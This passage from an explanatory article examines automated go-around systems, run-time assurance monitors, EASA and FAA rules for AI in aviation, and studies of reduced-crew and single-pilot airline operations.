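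A manufacturer could therefore argue that the machine should only have to match the crew. If it missed one blocked runway in 1,000, it would be much safer than the hypothetical pilot and still fail the test by a factor of 100. This is a strong argument for adding the machine to a crew, where its misses matter less, but a weaker one for removing the crew, because a machine that matches the pilot at watching the runway does not replace the pilot's other work, such as dealing with smoke, a confused controller or jammed flaps.

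Automating the decision also moves airline policy into the aircraft's design. An airline that wants its crews to go around at 300 feet instead of 500 can change its manual and retrain them. If the limit is in software, the manufacturer may have to change the system, test it and get it approved again. Blanks and colleagues ask how such changes would reach the aircraft quickly enough after a safety problem. They also doubt that the methods for assuring a design will transfer well to operational decisions, which depend heavily on experience and on adapting to traffic and weather. They suggest that regulators could approve some departures from the rules in advance, as part of the airline's procedures. Regulators could, for example, approve a go-around that ignores an assigned altitude to avoid another aircraft, but only if somebody had thought of that situation beforehand.

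### Run-time assurance and a go-around monitor

Designers who cannot prove that a complex system is safe can use run-time assurance. A simpler, trusted system monitors the complex one in flight and switches to a safe fallback when limits are reached. ASTM's standard practice F3269 covers this method. Auto GCAS works on a similar principle, but it monitors a pilot rather than another system.

Suppose a neural network steers an airliner to the runway by camera. A monitor receives height, speed, descent rate and distance from the correct path. If any of these reaches a limit, the monitor disconnects the network and engages an ordinary automatic go-around. The monitor consists of a few comparisons, so engineers can test it far more completely than the network. If the two are independent enough, ARP4754B lets engineers develop the monitor to level A and the network to a lower level.

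The limits have to leave enough height for the go-around. If the aircraft descends at v feet per second, the monitor takes τ seconds to act, the aircraft curves upwards with acceleration a, and it must clear an obstacle c feet tall, then the lowest height for starting is

h = vτ + v² ÷ 2a + c

With the earlier values (a sink rate of 12.3 feet per second, 0.15 g and a 15-foot vehicle) and a half-second delay, h is about 37 feet. At a sink rate of 20 feet per second, h rises to about 66 feet. A monitor with a fixed limit of 40 feet would act in time on a normal approach but too late on the steeper one, which is more likely to need a go-around.

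Every landing passes through this height, so the monitor can't trigger a go-around whenever the aircraft reaches it. Just above this height, the monitor must confirm that the approach is stable and the runway is clear, and trigger a go-around if it can't. Below it, the aircraft may no longer be able to avoid the vehicle by going around, and landing and braking hard may be the better fallback. The fallback changes in a similar way at alert height.

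Run-time assurance works well for detecting excess speed or a bad flight path, because a simple program can check both against trusted instruments. It is much less useful for detecting a blocked runway. The monitor would need its own network to recognise a fuel truck in a camera image, and that network would be as hard to verify as the first one. The monitor could get simpler evidence from radar or from position signals that vehicles broadcast, but it would miss any vehicle that the radar could not pick out or that broadcast no signal.

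The monitor can also trigger its fallback, a go-around, when none is needed. Go-arounds carry their own risks, so the safety assessment has to include needless ones, especially those begun at a low height.

### EASA's proposals for artificial intelligence

The traditional certification process is hard to apply to machine learning. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace the requirement "go around if the speed exceeds the limit" to particular lines of code and check them. A trained network has no lines of code for "recognise a truck". Its behaviour comes from its training examples, so the certification evidence has to cover those examples and how the network performs on new ones.

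EASA (2026) sets out four levels of AI in a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators. The last column of the table below applies each level to an aborted landing.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorting old flight recordings |
| 1 | Helps a person take in information, analyse it or decide | SafeTeam's prediction of an unstable approach |
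| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A go-around that the pilot can cancel |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A go-around with no pilot on board |

The levels apply only to AI, so an automatic go-around based on a few fixed speed limits could go through the ordinary certification process even if nobody could override it. The levels also do not measure danger. A Level 1 assistant whose advice leads crews to land when they should go around could do more harm than a Level 2 system that occasionally commands a needless go-around.

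EASA published its first rule proposal on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA intends to become a general framework for aviation. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace, 2025) reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the framework to specific areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency in September 2026 as still moving towards those specific requirements. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule by October.

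Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, and it took comments until 12 August. The paper adds Level 3 and two techniques that the AHMIIAS co-pilot used: symbolic AI, which includes if-then rules like those in Soar, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In Level 3 operations the human may be remote or absent. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier EASA opinion that Blanks and colleagues quote, under which "a human is always in command". An absent person could command a landing only by choosing the machine's settings beforehand.

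For systems that keep a pilot, EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants regulators to ask whether the pilot's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. If regulators apply that test strictly, a manufacturer could not get a go-around system approved by giving the pilot a cancel button and 2 seconds to press it.

### The machine-learning standard and FAA policy

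EASA's proposals set out what manufacturers must show. Engineers also need an agreed method for showing it, which SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been developing together since 2019. The document, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning.

The target date for ED-324 has slipped by about six months. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation at an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning has a target of June 2027, so agreed methods for landing systems trained by trial and error will probably take longer.

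In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA favours introducing AI gradually and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight. The second kind is harder to approve because it keeps changing after it has been tested. As of October 2026, the FAA does not appear to have proposed binding requirements like EASA's. Until it does, manufacturers have to agree with the FAA on how each project will meet the existing rules.

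In late September 2026, the FAA ended exemptions that had let pilots fly certain old Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the jets' certificates require two pilots. AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* reports that, over 18 years, these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Citations approved for one pilot. The FAA concluded that the exemptions did not provide an equivalent level of safety.

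The accident comparison is weak evidence about the value of a second pilot. The FAA calculated the rate per aircraft, so jets that flew more hours would look more dangerous. According to The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), the FAA also had to assume how many pilots were on board. Both groups in the comparison had one pilot, so it tests whether a cockpit designed for two is riskier when one pilot flies it. The FAA had another good reason to act, because it found incomplete training records and falsified pilot checks. Thirteen of the 14 exemption holders it reviewed lost their exemptions or could not extend them.

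### What a second pilot contributes

*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes a NASA and FAA study that measured the effect of crew size more directly. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. Some flights had two pilots throughout. On others, one pilot rested during the cruise, or a pilot flew alone. Eighteen pilots flew the normal descent and landing by themselves. The researchers introduced six problems, such as a fuel leak, unreliable airspeed readings and a rudder trim that moved by itself.

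Every crew landed safely, including the lone pilots. But the lone pilots had a significantly higher workload when something went wrong, and they dropped tasks, skipped steps and made mistakes. Two-pilot crews also made mistakes, but they used checklists more accurately and kept closer to the intended flight path. They also had more experience to draw on; for example, a pilot might know of a suitable nearby airport that airliners seldom use.

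Pilots rated safety as unacceptable when they flew alone, even on normal flights. However, they have an obvious interest in keeping the two-pilot standard, and they had no new equipment to help them fly alone. The safe landings do not show that flying alone is safe enough either, because a few dozen flights could easily miss a difference that caused one accident in a million. The tasks that pilots dropped are more useful evidence. A runway check is easy to drop because it makes no difference on almost every flight.

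The safety assessment leaves out some of what pilots contribute. In about a quarter of the major incidents in the study that Neogi and colleagues cite (45% of the 55% that involved an equipment malfunction), pilots dealt with a malfunction that had no written procedure. Designers who did not foresee the need for a checklist would probably not have programmed an automatic response. A machine could therefore meet the limit for every failure on the analysts' list and still be less safe than the crew it replaced.

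The figures include only incidents that pilots resolved, so they do not give a success rate. They also leave out flights on which the crew caused the danger, for example by continuing a very bad approach. Werfelman notes that nobody has data on how often pilots prevent accidents. Without that data, neither supporters nor opponents of smaller crews can calculate the net effect of removing a pilot.

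Neogi and colleagues dispute another common claim, that people are bad at monitoring, which would make the second pilot less valuable. They say the 1951 report usually cited for it describes people as poor *passive* monitors. The pilot monitoring an airliner's approach has a much more active job than somebody watching an automatic system that almost never fails.

### EASA's study of smaller crews

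In Europe, the operating rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, or in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The design standard, CS-25, requires only a crew large enough for safe operation, taking into account tasks such as controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions and making command decisions. Before an airline could fly these aircraft with one pilot, EASA would have to change the operating rules, and the manufacturer would have to prove that one pilot was enough for safe operation.

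Manufacturers asked EASA about two ways of flying with fewer pilots at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies during the cruise while the other sleeps, and both are at the controls for landing. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot flies the whole flight alone. EASA commissioned a study of both from a group led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, which reported in June 2025.

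*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the research on the cruise phase. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots, and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. They then went through the tasks and emergencies of a normal flight and asked what would change if only one pilot were awake.

In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. When an emergency ended the rest period early, crews found it hard to work as a team again. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, though it did not measurably affect performance in this experiment. In one case in the A350, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion,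 and the crew corrected the mistake after the second pilot returned to the cockpit.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" between eMCO and normal crews could not currently be demonstrated. The main gaps were in detecting an incapacitated pilot, replacing the cross-check, and dealing with grogginess, fatigue and toilet breaks.

The study found that nobody could show eMCO would be as safe, but it did not show that eMCO would be less safe. One reason for the lack of proof is that manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the equipment they planned, so the researchers could not count its benefits. The result is therefore little guide to what a better cockpit could achieve.

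### Approach and landing with one pilot

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), the companion report on single-pilot flights, relies on published research and the eMCO results and includes no landing trials of its own. It identifies takeoff and landing as the most critical times for a pilot to become incapacitated, because a slow handover to an automatic system is most likely to cause an accident close to the ground.

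Aviation doctors use a calculation known as the 1% rule, which shows how much depends on the second pilot. A pilot with a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year has about a one-in-a-million chance in any given hour. Suppose that a tenth of each flight is critical, and that the other pilot fails to take over in time in one of every 100 cases during that tenth. The chance of an accident per flight hour is then

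1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion

This matches the limit for a catastrophic failure. If there is no second pilot and the aircraft cannot land itself, every incapacitation ends in an accident, and the chance of an accident rises to one in a million.

To bring the chance back to one in a billion, an automatic system would have to save at least 999 of every 1,000 aircraft whose pilot collapsed. Rutten and colleagues cite a lower rate of incapacitation, 0.45 per 10 million flight hours, which would allow the system to fail once in 45 emergencies. They also report a survey in which pilots noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and many of these cases were probably tiredness, but a detector that looked only for unconscious pilots would miss most of them.

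The detector must also avoid taking over from healthy pilots. If it did so once in 100,000 flight hours, it would take control from ten healthy pilots for each incapacitated one, even at the higher incapacitation rate of one per million flight hours.

Slow detection is another problem. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, and the slowest took 4 minutes. An airliner descends from 1,000 feet to the runway in 81 seconds. On approach, the required callouts should reveal an unresponsive colleague much sooner than in the study. Rutten and colleagues want a single-pilot aircraft to detect incapacitation almost instantly in phases such as approach, or to have automatic protection that keeps it within safe limits. Like a crew, a machine could check for a response at 1,000 and 500 feet and take over if there was none, but an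 awake pilot busy with a gust might also fail to answer.

The lone pilot would also have no one to question a decision to land. Rutten and colleagues expect aircraft systems to cross-check some predictable tasks. Detecting an unstable approach should be among the easiest, because speed and flight path are measurable. Checking whether heavy rain ahead justifies a go-around is much harder. A pilot on the ground could help with that, but would depend on the radio link and may have been watching uneventful flights for hours.

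Rutten and colleagues infer from this that the aircraft would in practice have to be able to fly and land by itself, and that the pilot's value would be in making decisions when something unforeseen happened. Single-pilot flight therefore looks less like an easy halfway step, because most of the certification work for an aircraft without pilots would have to be finished first. The remaining pilot would spend most flights monitoring.

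### Positions and timetable

Pilots' unions want two pilots at the controls throughout the flight. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, said after the study that the idea of flying with one pilot at the controls had stalled. In FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*, the association's technical director, Juan-Carlos Lozano, calls the push for eMCO commercially driven and says that new technology must add to the two-pilot crew, not replace it. Unions have jobs to protect, but that doesn't affect whether the study's gaps are real.

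On the other side, Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, has said he would like one pilot to fly the airline's Boeing 737s. Manufacturers have been more cautious in public. Rutten and colleagues report that the aims Airbus presented for eMCO in 2022 include managing an incapacitated or drowsy pilot, reducing workload, and giving the pilot more help with failures, while preserving the pilot's role and responsibilities. According to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025), the study's consultation group included Airbus, Embraer, Dassault and the pilots' associations.

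The savings from eMCO may be smaller than either side assumes. eMCO is meant to let airlines fly long routes with fewer relief pilots, but Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators would relax the limits on pilots' working hours. Without that change, the researchers do not expect an economic benefit, and airlines would still have to pay for equipment and training.

EASA says the result matched its expectations, and it had already said that reduced crews would need different cockpits. It will now focus on a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness, which airlines will first use with two pilots. The agency will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show a safety benefit.

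| Development | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA's general AI proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Published November 2025, not final |
| EASA's proposal for particular areas of aviation | Planned for 2026 |
| EASA's guidance on Level 3 | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 on machine learning | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| eMCO and single-pilot airliners in Europe | No date |

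EASA's order makes sense for go-around systems, because a crew can catch a system's mistakes while the airline learns how common they are. But flights with two pilots won't show how a lone pilot behaves when tired, surprised or tempted to continue a bad approach. To learn that, EASA would need trials in which one pilot flies the whole approach and a second steps in only to prevent an accident.
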